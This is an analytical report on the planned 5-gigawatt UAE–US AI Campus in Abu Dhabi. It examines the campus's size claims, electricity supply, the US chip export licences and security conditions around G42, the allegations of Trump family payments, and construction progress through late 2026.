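# The 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi: claims, security conditions, construction and chip exports

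## May 2025: the announcement and its claim of size

The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned complex of data centres in Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its buildings would house large numbers of networked computers containing the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The American and Emirati governments announced the project on 15 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They said it would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, cover ten square miles (about 26 square kilometres) and be the largest AI campus outside the United States. G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it.

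Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the ceremony at the Qasr Al Watan palace. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The campus would provide computing to US hyperscalers (operators of very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and other officially approved cloud providers. From Abu Dhabi, they could serve the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 km, with little network delay. The finished site would run on nuclear, solar and gas power and include a science park. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres, and both governments promised to keep the chips from unauthorised users. The department did not give a cost, a completion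 date or a list of tenants.

G42 is closely tied to the Emirati state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he spoke for the government in the Commerce Department's release as head of its AI council. The company's data-centre arm is Khazna and its cloud arm is Core42. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes G42 as by far the dominant player in the UAE's data-centre market. It names Microsoft as G42's biggest customer, with a $1.5 billion investment in the company and a seat on its board.

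### How 200 megawatts, 1 gigawatt and 5 gigawatts fit together

A week later, on 22 May, G42 and five foreign companies announced the campus's first named tenant, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The UAE president's website carried the announcement as *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would operate it with the cloud company Oracle. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems and Cisco the networking. The Japanese investment group SoftBank was also a partner. The name comes from Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had already started in the United States. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

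Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE, which is itself a fifth of the campus, so only 4% of what the two presidents had announced had a date attached. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, an engineering-society blog post that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, described the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE as not yet final and said Emirati leaders were still looking for tenants for the other 4 gigawatts. G42 would pay for the Stargate UAE buildings. A company spokesperson later said, in Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*, that neither the rest of the 1 gigawatt nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion timeline.

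### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or a million kilowatts. It measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity, and it leaves open how many chips are inside or how much computing they do. Getting from power to chips takes an assumption about the hardware. Nvidia's GB300 comes as a server with 72 chips, and the analyst firm TrendForce put its draw at about 140 kilowatts, a figure that appeared in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. For the first 200 megawatts:

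$$\frac{200{,}000\ \text{kW}}{140\ \text{kW per server}} \approx 1{,}430\ \text{servers}, \qquad 1{,}430 \times 72 \approx 103{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

Press reports rounded this to 100,000. The same sum gives about 510,000 chips for 1 gigawatt and 2.6 million for 5 gigawatts.

The ratio, 1.94 kilowatts per chip, looks about right. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the research group Epoch AI recorded 100,800 more chips of the same generation and 206 megawatts of extra power in November 2026, or 2.04 kilowatts per chip (*AI data centers updates*). This check is weaker than it seems because Epoch AI sometimes derives a site's power from its chip count. IEEE ComSoc's figure of a million top-end chips per gigawatt, cooling included, allows only 1 kilowatt per chip, which is too little for this hardware.

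The 140 kilowatts cover only the server, but a site also uses power for cooling and loses some in conversion, which could lower the chip counts considerably. Epoch AI puts total facility power at 20–50% above IT power, the share that reaches the computers. The partners did not specify in either May announcement which of the two they meant. If they meant total facility power, 5 gigawatts would support roughly 1.7 to 2.1 million GB300 chips, and the first 200 megawatts would support 69,000 to 86,000.

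Newer chips, however, can do more computing with the same power. Computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would provide the same total computing power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 megawatts and about 2.02 million for the full gigawatt, which it projects for early 2028. That is eight times the computing for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. Nobody is likely to fill 5 gigawatts with GB300s, so the 2.6 million figure is only a rough guide to scale.

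### Is it the largest outside the United States?

As a statement about plans, this claim is fairly well supported. No site that Epoch AI tracks has a planned capacity near 5 gigawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published by Epoch AI, lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as the biggest, at about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. The next four are also American. The largest Chinese sites in Epoch AI's November 2026 updates are much smaller.

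| Site | Running, November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 0 MW | 5,000 MW announced; 1,000 MW in Epoch AI's projection |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, US | below 636 MW | 2,263 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, US | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, US | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | 197 MW | 453 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 351 MW |

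This comparison unfairly favours Abu Dhabi, though. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. By that standard the campus counts for 1 gigawatt, which would put it behind all five of the American leaders. The other 4 gigawatts should be compared with rival announcements, but Epoch AI's list leaves those out, such as projects announced in India or the larger second phase that one unconfirmed report gives for the *Huawei Horinger* entry. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) does cover announcements. North America accounted for 80% of the power in the giant projects that developers proposed in 2025, but this regional total cannot be used to rank single sites.

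The closest rival by announced capacity is in Saudi Arabia, where Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, is planning more than 6 gigawatts, according to a Bloomberg report in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That total covers the whole kingdom, so it does not displace a claim about one campus. The plans were much smaller in May 2025, when Patel and colleagues put them at up to 1 gigawatt over five years, half with AMD chips and half with Nvidia's. BCG, the consulting firm, later gave Humain's aim as 1.9 gigawatts. Gulf targets can grow sixfold in sixteen months without any construction, so I would not put much weight on a ranking of them. The Saudi figure becomes a fair comparison if the UAE spreads its own 5 gigawatts over several sites.

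Forecasts for what the region will build are lower. In January 2026, Strategy&'s *The gigawatt bubble* forecast that data-centre capacity across the Gulf Cooperation Council states would rise from 1 gigawatt to 4 gigawatts or more in five years. At 5 gigawatts, the campus alone would exceed the low end of that forecast. Patel and colleagues had forecast a higher figure in May 2025, over 6 gigawatts in the Middle East by 2030.

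If "largest" referred to operating sites, the claim was untrue. The site had no data centres in May 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it at 0 megawatts on 18 November 2026, with the first 200 megawatts due that December, though the newest satellite image behind that entry was a year old. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts of IT power in early November 2026 and at 1,246 by late November, when the five largest operating AI data centres were all American.

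The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would roughly match Huawei's Wuhu site on power, since the two differ by 3 megawatts and Epoch AI's estimates are often off by more than that. It would have far more computing capacity, at 253,000 H100-equivalents against 53,000 at Wuhu and 81,000 at Horinger, because Nvidia's current chips do far more computing per watt than most of those Huawei has installed. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. The first 200 megawatts would have exceeded that, but by November 2026 the same hardware would equal about 17% of Colossus 2's capacity.

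### How the claim changed in the retelling

The Commerce Department's wording was loose. Its headline announced the "unveiling of Phase 1", and its summary spoke of "breaking ground" on a 1-gigawatt data centre, followed by "largest such deployment outside of the US", which could refer to the 1 gigawatt or the 5. Emirati leaders actually showed Trump a large model of the campus, according to IEEE ComSoc. Patel and colleagues repeated on 16 May that the first gigawatt had already broken ground, but judging by satellite images, land clearing for the first two buildings began on 9 June 2025, 25 days after the ceremony.

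The business publication MEED gave the best early version of the claim. Its *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025) said the campus would be the largest outside the US "once completed", although it credited the statement to the State Department. Six days later the Stargate UAE partners said in the present tense that the full campus "is the largest such deployment". Combs, in *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi*, for the Emirati newspaper The National, softened the claim to "one of the largest" and attributed that to the Commerce Department, which had made the stronger claim. TechRepublic's *In 'Major Milestone,' US and UAE Team Up* (2025) put "World's Largest AI Campus" in the headline and "outside the United States" only in the text. By September, AIM Congress' *Stargate UAE launches as largest AI campus beyond U.S* (2025) had applied the claim to Stargate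 UAE, which is a fifth of the campus.

By 2026, Reuters was describing the project's size cautiously, as "one of the biggest outside the U.S." (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). This is the safest wording because the project's owners are still changing the plan.

A separate news story from the same week said that every UAE resident would get ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription, for free. The story had some basis, since IEEE ComSoc attributed to OpenAI a statement that an "enhanced version of ChatGPT" would be free nationwide as part of the deal. But the partners' joint announcement of 22 May contains no such offer. In it, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says only that every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE would be able to connect its data to advanced AI models. His remark covers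 organisations, not individual residents, and doesn't mention a price.

### Where the electricity would come from

Running 5 gigawatts continuously for a year takes 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), an October article in The National, put the full campus's demand as equivalent to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. That estimate probably uses the 2025 national total of 173 TWh from Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*, since 43.8 TWh is 25% of that total. By the same calculation, Stargate UAE would use the equivalent of 5% and the first 200 megawatts 1%.

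A quarter is a reasonable estimate, though partly by chance. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, which would reduce the campus's consumption to 26–35 TWh a year. But if the 5 gigawatts are IT power, cooling and losses would add to that. At 70% use and a 40% overhead, the two adjustments almost cancel out.

The UAE's existing reactors could not power the campus, although nuclear comes first in the official list of energy sources. They generate 21% of the country's electricity, according to Wood Mackenzie, or roughly 36 TWh a year, and other customers already use it. American hyperscalers generally sign long contracts with independent developers, who then build a wind or solar farm, but UAE regulations do not allow this. Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), a state company, is the sole buyer and supplier of power in Abu Dhabi. Unless the government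 makes an exception, "nuclear, solar and gas" probably just describes the grid's mix of energy sources.

EWEC has contracted two new projects with AI data centres in mind. One is Al Dhafra, a 1-gigawatt gas plant that the Abu Dhabi utility TAQA will own and run under a 24-year contract from April 2025. TAQA completed the financing, about AED3.6 billion ($980 million), in December 2025. The other is a solar and battery project from Masdar, the emirate's renewable-energy company. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) reports that it combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver up to 1 gigawatt around the clock. Both projects are due online in 2027, according to the energy newsletter MEES.

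An industry source in MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) described the gas plant as backup for the solar project when the sun and the batteries fall short. If so, the two projects together would secure about 1 gigawatt of dependable supply rather than 2. That is enough for Stargate UAE, before any cooling overhead, but leaves nothing for the other 4 gigawatts. Planning for both projects also began months before the campus announcement, and TAQA and EWEC have assigned the gas plant's output to "data centre projects" in general. The first 200 megawatts, planned for 2026, would have to start on the existing grid. This should be manageable, since the UAE had 43.5 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2023, according to PE Media Network's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*.

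Supplying the full 5 gigawatts from solar and batteries at Masdar's ratio would take about 26 gigawatts of panels and 95 gigawatt-hours of storage. More gas would be quicker, but the UAE already imports about 2 billion cubic feet a day from Qatar. Twelve days after the campus was announced, the energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, welcomed it and in the same speech called the demand from data centres "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

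Wood Mackenzie does not expect demand on that scale soon. It forecasts that all the UAE's data centres will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The increase equals about 340 megawatts of constant use, which would cover the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE but not the full 1 gigawatt if it were heavily used, let alone the whole campus. The forecast may be too low. Wood Mackenzie described Stargate UAE as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42, confusing it with Microsoft's investment in G42, so I doubt that its model included the cluster's real size.

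Abu Dhabi is still adding generating capacity. In November 2026, TAQA, EWEC and their partners completed the financing of Taweelah C, a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). The plant could in principle cover more than half of the missing 4 gigawatts, but it will feed a grid with many other customers, and its backers have not linked it to the campus.

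## 2024 to June 2026: security conditions, chip licences and objections

The chips for the campus have to come from American companies, which need US government permission to ship them. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023, for fear that some would end up in China, according to the Bloomberg report in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Exporters apply for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls such sales. The main worry is diversion, the passing of chips, or of access to them, to someone the US has not authorised. Access is easier to pass on than hardware, because a customer in China could use a server in Abu Dhabi over a network.

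The Biden administration slowed chip licences for the region and then wrote a worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion framework, that capped chip sales to the UAE and many other countries. In May 2025, days before the campus ceremony, the Trump administration said it would drop the rule. That removed the cap, but exporters still needed licences.

### G42's ties with China

G42 was a hard case because it had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, and held stakes in Chinese technology firms. In December 2023, soon after the New York Times reported on these ties, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American (Fortune, 2023). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not "work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

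Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. He made the request in the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), which alleged that G42 had extensive dealings with Chinese military companies and intelligence services. G42 denied this, and by mid-February it had sold Chinese investments, a sale Gallagher welcomed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

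After the exit, G42's China fund remained under the control of companies overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. In July 2024 BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company he oversees, had taken over the fund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance (TikTok's parent) and the online retailer JD.com.

Microsoft (2024) announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, in return for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. The deal required negotiation with the Biden administration. According to press accounts in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure, and had already reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back in China. Microsoft and G42 also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement"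 covering cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer checks. The name is misleading because, although both governments advised on the agreement, Microsoft itself describes it as a framework "between two private companies". Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser under Biden, called the investment a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that US spy agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology which China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 rejected the claims as "false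 and defamatory allegations" from sources with questionable motives, as quoted in The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025).

The account rests on anonymous sources describing intelligence that no agency has published. The Week's headline also overstates it. A former senior CIA expert told the Financial Times that China built and delivered both missiles during the 2010s, so G42's software, if the report is right, improved weapons that already existed. More important for the campus, any transfer happened before G42 promised to drop Huawei, so it would not have breached that promise. It still affects how far G42 can be trusted, and the Biden administration saw it that way. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, reportedly told Emirati officials "one strike and you're out".

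### What the UAE and G42 agreed to

The two governments published very little of their May 2025 agreement. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which the Commerce Department also posted, is four short paragraphs long. It refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them and to "robust US security standards" without naming any, and it leaves the follow-up to a working group due within 30 days. More detail is in the US Department of Commerce release on the campus and in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). These are press documents, with no penalties and no definition of a breach. Judging by what each condition requires, a breach would show in these ways:

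| Condition | Who must meet it | How a breach would show | Public text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Companies renting out the computing, under rules from both governments | A tenant proves to be a front for a barred user | Yes, in one sentence; no procedure |
| Computing reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | G42 and the operators | An unapproved provider among the tenants | Yes, but no list of approved providers |
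| Operation by American companies | G42 and its US partners | Contracts or staffing that put someone else in charge | Yes, in Lutnick's statement |
| Cutting AI ties with China | G42 | Huawei equipment on site, or Chinese holdings in ownership records | G42's own statements; the 2023 understanding only from reports |
| Investment in US data centres | The UAE and its funds | American projects smaller than the Emirati ones | Yes; the dollar-for-dollar version only from reports |
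| G42's compliance system | G42 | Unknown users or odd computing loads in the logs | G42's and the embassy's descriptions |

The condition that American companies operate the campus is the easiest of these to check, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE. But the condition cannot apply to everything if G42 gets its own chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was less strict than Lutnick, saying that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips.

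The investment condition is unrelated to security, and three versions of it have been published. The White House said that the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025), sources described a draft under which G42 would build a similar facility in the US for each one it built in the UAE. Bloomberg later reported that Emirati investment would match chip shipments dollar for dollar. This is the only condition that Washington is known to have enforced. A US official told Bloomberg that the first chip approvals came only after the UAE had made concrete investment plans.

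G42 says its data centres use only Western hardware and keep the computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling controls (Semafor, *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025). It says it also screens customers, staff and visitors, bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites, and monitors for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a dangerously large model. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

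By 2026 G42 was piloting a further system, the "common operating picture", to show American partners in real time who was using US chips in the UAE. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (a small unit of text that a model processes). Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, called it "incredibly positive" and said it was voluntary. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report from Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, objects that G42 would be shaping standards that serve its own interest in buying more chips. Such a system should catch an unknown user, but a front company with an approved account would look like any other customer unless someone had checked who owned it.

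### The licences, in order

The most frequently cited figure, 500,000 chips a year, comes from a draft agreement that Reuters and Bloomberg reported from anonymous sources in May 2025, and no licence has been issued for that number. The draft would run at least to 2027 and perhaps, by Reuters' account, to 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. Fortune (2025), carrying Bloomberg's story, put G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s. Washington had earlier considered about 100,000 chips a year for the whole UAE. Neither government has published the 500,000 figure, but Bloomberg still described it as the plan in October, so it is fairly reliable as the ceiling American officials had in mind. At 500,000 chips a year, filling the full campus with GB300s would take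 about five years.

Actual approvals have been much smaller. Under Biden, Microsoft obtained licences to bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, into the UAE. In September 2025 it received the Trump administration's first licences for the country, covering the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft is using the September licences for GB300s, so the number of physical chips is far lower, perhaps 7,500 if one GB300 counts as eight A100s. The chips are for Microsoft's data centres around the country, and the company has not linked them to the campus.

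In October Bloomberg reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports for projects in the UAE. The buyers were American and included Oracle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). That total may include Microsoft's September licences. G42 received nothing in this round, even though Sheikh Tahnoon and its executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to ask.

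On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements that day. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that Bloomberg's sources would not describe them either.

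At 140 kilowatts for a server of 72 chips, the authorisation covers:

$$\frac{35{,}000}{72} \times 140\ \text{kW} \approx 68{,}000\ \text{kW} = 68\ \text{MW}$$

This is about a third of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, or 40% to 50% if the 200 megawatts include cooling and losses. These shares are upper limits, because G42 (2025) named Stargate UAE as one of several projects that the approval would speed up and did not say that it would receive all the chips.

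Someone else therefore has to supply up to 68,000 chips, or G42 needs a second authorisation. Oracle is the most likely source because it will help operate the cluster and already has a licence for projects in the UAE, though the number of chips on that licence is not public. G42 has also built ties with other American chipmakers, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, but the partners chose Nvidia hardware for Stargate UAE. In May 2026 Al Otaiba said that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and more were on the way, but he did not give a number. The approval for 35,000 chips remained the only one for G42 itself with a publicly known number until a new export rule eased the process that July.

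### The case for the exports and the case against

Sacks argued for the administration in October 2025 that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", whereas Biden's limits had driven Gulf countries towards China. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think-tank, argues that Gulf data centres built on American technology would help the US surpass the scale of China's AI exports across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) says the November approvals are also valuable as a regulatory precedent. Brett McGurk, Biden's former Middle East coordinator, doubts that the US can win the AI race without partners who have spare capital and energy. He now advises Cisco, a Stargate UAE partner.

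By July 2025 Huawei was offering Emirati customers a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model, plus remote access to better systems in China, and had made little headway. Sacks took this as a reason to hurry, while other Trump officials concluded that Huawei had little to sell. Their reading of 2025 is better, but a campus meant to run for decades will outlast Huawei's current shortage of good chips, and customers the campus wins early may stay with American suppliers. Chhabra's point about the Microsoft deal is stronger, because Washington got Huawei equipment removed in exchange for American technology. That deal is also a reason not to hurry, since Biden's officials got the concession by withholding approval until G42 agreed.

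The most direct call to stop came from Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute. In FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), Burnham called for an intelligence review of the missile allegations, stricter physical and cyber safeguards, and a possible suspension of technology transfers, including the revocation of existing licences. Burnham concedes that the missile report is unconfirmed and does not accuse G42 of diverting American chips. The argument is based on a record of dealings with China. G42 replies that its current controls "meet and exceed" licence conditions. Those controls look convincing against smuggling, since an inspector can count server racks, but they are harder to judge against Chinese use over a network, because an outsider would need to see the customer records and logs.

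Some of the sharpest doubts came from administration officials, who told Bloomberg that the May accord lacked detailed security conditions and that the US had got too little in return, particularly on China, for raising the annual figure from 100,000 chips to 500,000. Others questioned whether such a large site should be abroad at all. Reuters wrote that the Gulf could become a third centre of AI computing power, after the US and China. The White House points to the matching investment, which should at least keep the UAE from building more at home than it pays for in America. The investment does not bring the Abu Dhabi chips back under American jurisdiction, however, and the UAE would have strong leverage in a dispute because it controls the land and the power supply.

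Some critics doubt that the UAE is a reliable partner. A former senior US official told Middle East Eye in November 2025, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US". The Senate staff report questions the UAE's conduct as well as its loyalty, citing evidence that it has armed the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. The report also notes that Peng Xiao previously ran a social media app that US intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. Supporters point to the UAE's record with other sensitive technology. Al Otaiba cited its advanced American weapons and its civilian nuclear programme under strict safeguards. These precedents are relevant, but a concealed customer could use chips over the internet, which is not possible with a reactor.

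### The payments to the Trump family's company

The chip deal also faces an allegation of corruption involving World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump and his sons launched the company in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. The stake stayed secret until the Wall Street Journal reported it a year later. According to the Senate report, Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the purchase.

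World Liberty publicly announced the second transaction in early May 2025, about two weeks before the campus announcement. It said that the Emirati investment firm MGX would pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, with World Liberty's USD1 token. USD1 is a stablecoin, meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer holds a reserve behind the tokens and earns interest on it, so the $2 billion was not itself a payment to the Trumps. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year while Binance held the tokens, with about $30 million of that going to the family. The Senate report says that Tahnoon owns MGX, but MGX is a state company that he chairs.

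The Senate report lists these payments alongside ten decisions that benefited the UAE. Four concern the chips or their safeguards: the end of Biden's rule, the draft agreement for 500,000 chips a year, the November authorisation and G42's role in a State Department technology-security programme. The others include an arms sale, a pardon for Binance's founder and MGX's 15% stake in TikTok's US business. The report understates the increase in chip access. It says that dropping Biden's rule let the UAE have three or four times as many chips, but Reuters had applied that multiple only to the computing power of G42's one-fifth share. By Reuters' figures, the full draft agreement would have given the country 15 to 20 times as much computing power.

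Senator Elizabeth Warren called the stake "corruption, plain and simple", according to Good Morning America. The staff report says only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. It cites no document or witness linking a payment to a licence, so the link remains an inference from timing, secrecy and the people involved. Some of the timing weighs against a link. The UAE had sought these chips since Biden's presidency, G42 missed the first round of licences, and Humain got an identical authorisation on the same day as G42. The comparison with Humain is imperfect, though, because Saudi Arabia has also courted the Trump family.

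The official denial, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" and that there are no conflicts of interest. According to The Defiant, Trump has said he did not know of the World Liberty deal when it was signed. If true, this would weaken the claim that a bargain was struck in January 2025. The trust is a poor defence, since his sons helped found the company that took the money, and the family's interest continued while his administration was deciding on G42's chips. In June 2026, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee asked for hearings, but the Republican majority decides whether to hold them.

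## June 2025 to December 2026: construction, the Iran war and a revised plan

Independent evidence confirms only two buildings on the campus, and both were unfinished in the latest high-resolution satellite image, from November 2025. They are meant to hold the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. G42 and its partners have promised since the project began to deliver that capacity in 2026, but no announcement or press report appears to confirm that any of it was running by early December 2026.

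### The building record

The earliest evidence comes from satellite images, which Epoch AI uses to date the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025. The next news came in October, when G42 said it had bought all the long-lead equipment (items that take many months to order and make), according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). G42 also said that the first mechanical systems had reached the site and that the structural work was well advanced.

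Hassan Al Naqbi, the chief executive of Khazna, made the project sound less advanced. He said the same day at Gitex, a technology conference in Dubai, that the foundations were the next stage and that building the "first operational campus" would take 18 to 24 months, or until between April and October 2027. He may have meant more than the first two buildings, since G42 repeated its 2026 date that day. Al Naqbi also hoped to finish the whole 1-gigawatt cluster within three years, but a G42 spokesperson did not confirm that date to Gulf News. Another G42 executive told the conference that the company was in "deep discussions" with American hyperscalers about the other 4 gigawatts, Maccioni reported for Reuters.

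The satellite image of 16 November 2025 shows the first two buildings partly constructed and no clear sign of a third. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, a G42 shareholder. On 5 December, he said more than 5,000 workers were on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, according to Kamel, in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. He said the steelwork weighed 1.5 times as much as the Eiffel Tower. He did not say how much concrete or steel the finished buildings would need, so these figures don't show what percentage of the work was complete. He also put the campus at 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter smaller than the 26 announced in May, without explaining the difference.

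Al Mubarak was the first to give a quarter for completion, and the date has since become later and less specific. In May 2026, Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reported an Emirati announcement that gave no month. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* gave the end of the year. By early September, Khazna was promising the fourth quarter, according to *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a Bloomberg story by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 had still not given a specific date.

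| When | Who | Kind of evidence | Date given for the first 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Stargate UAE partners | Company statement | 2026 |
| October 2025 | G42 | Company statement | 2026 |
| December 2025 | Al Mubarak, Mubadala | Shareholder's statement | Third quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | TradeArabia | Press report | Before the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Khazna | Company statement | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
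| November 2026 | Epoch AI | Estimate from satellite images and other data | December 2026 |

Khazna said in September that it "remains on track". That is true of the original deadline, 31 December, but not of Al Mubarak's. The war may have caused the delay, but no company has given a reason. Work continued during the war, though people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the builders had added measures to protect workers when the fighting was at its worst.

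Khazna and OpenAI also promised different things. Khazna is a developer, so it can meet its date to "deliver" 200 megawatts by handing over finished buildings with power and cooling, even if most of the racks are empty. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised that the capacity would "go live", which also requires chips. G42's only licence with a published number covers at most about a third of the chips needed.

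### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI bases its timeline on satellite images, company statements and the expected supply of chips. Its November 2026 entry still shows 0 megawatts running and gives 1 December as the start date for the first two buildings.

The entry relies on a year-old image, so its zero is poor evidence that the site was idle in November. The zero is probably just what the timeline gives for any day before 1 December. For the same reason, if the entry now shows 200 megawatts, that would not mean anyone had seen the buildings operating.

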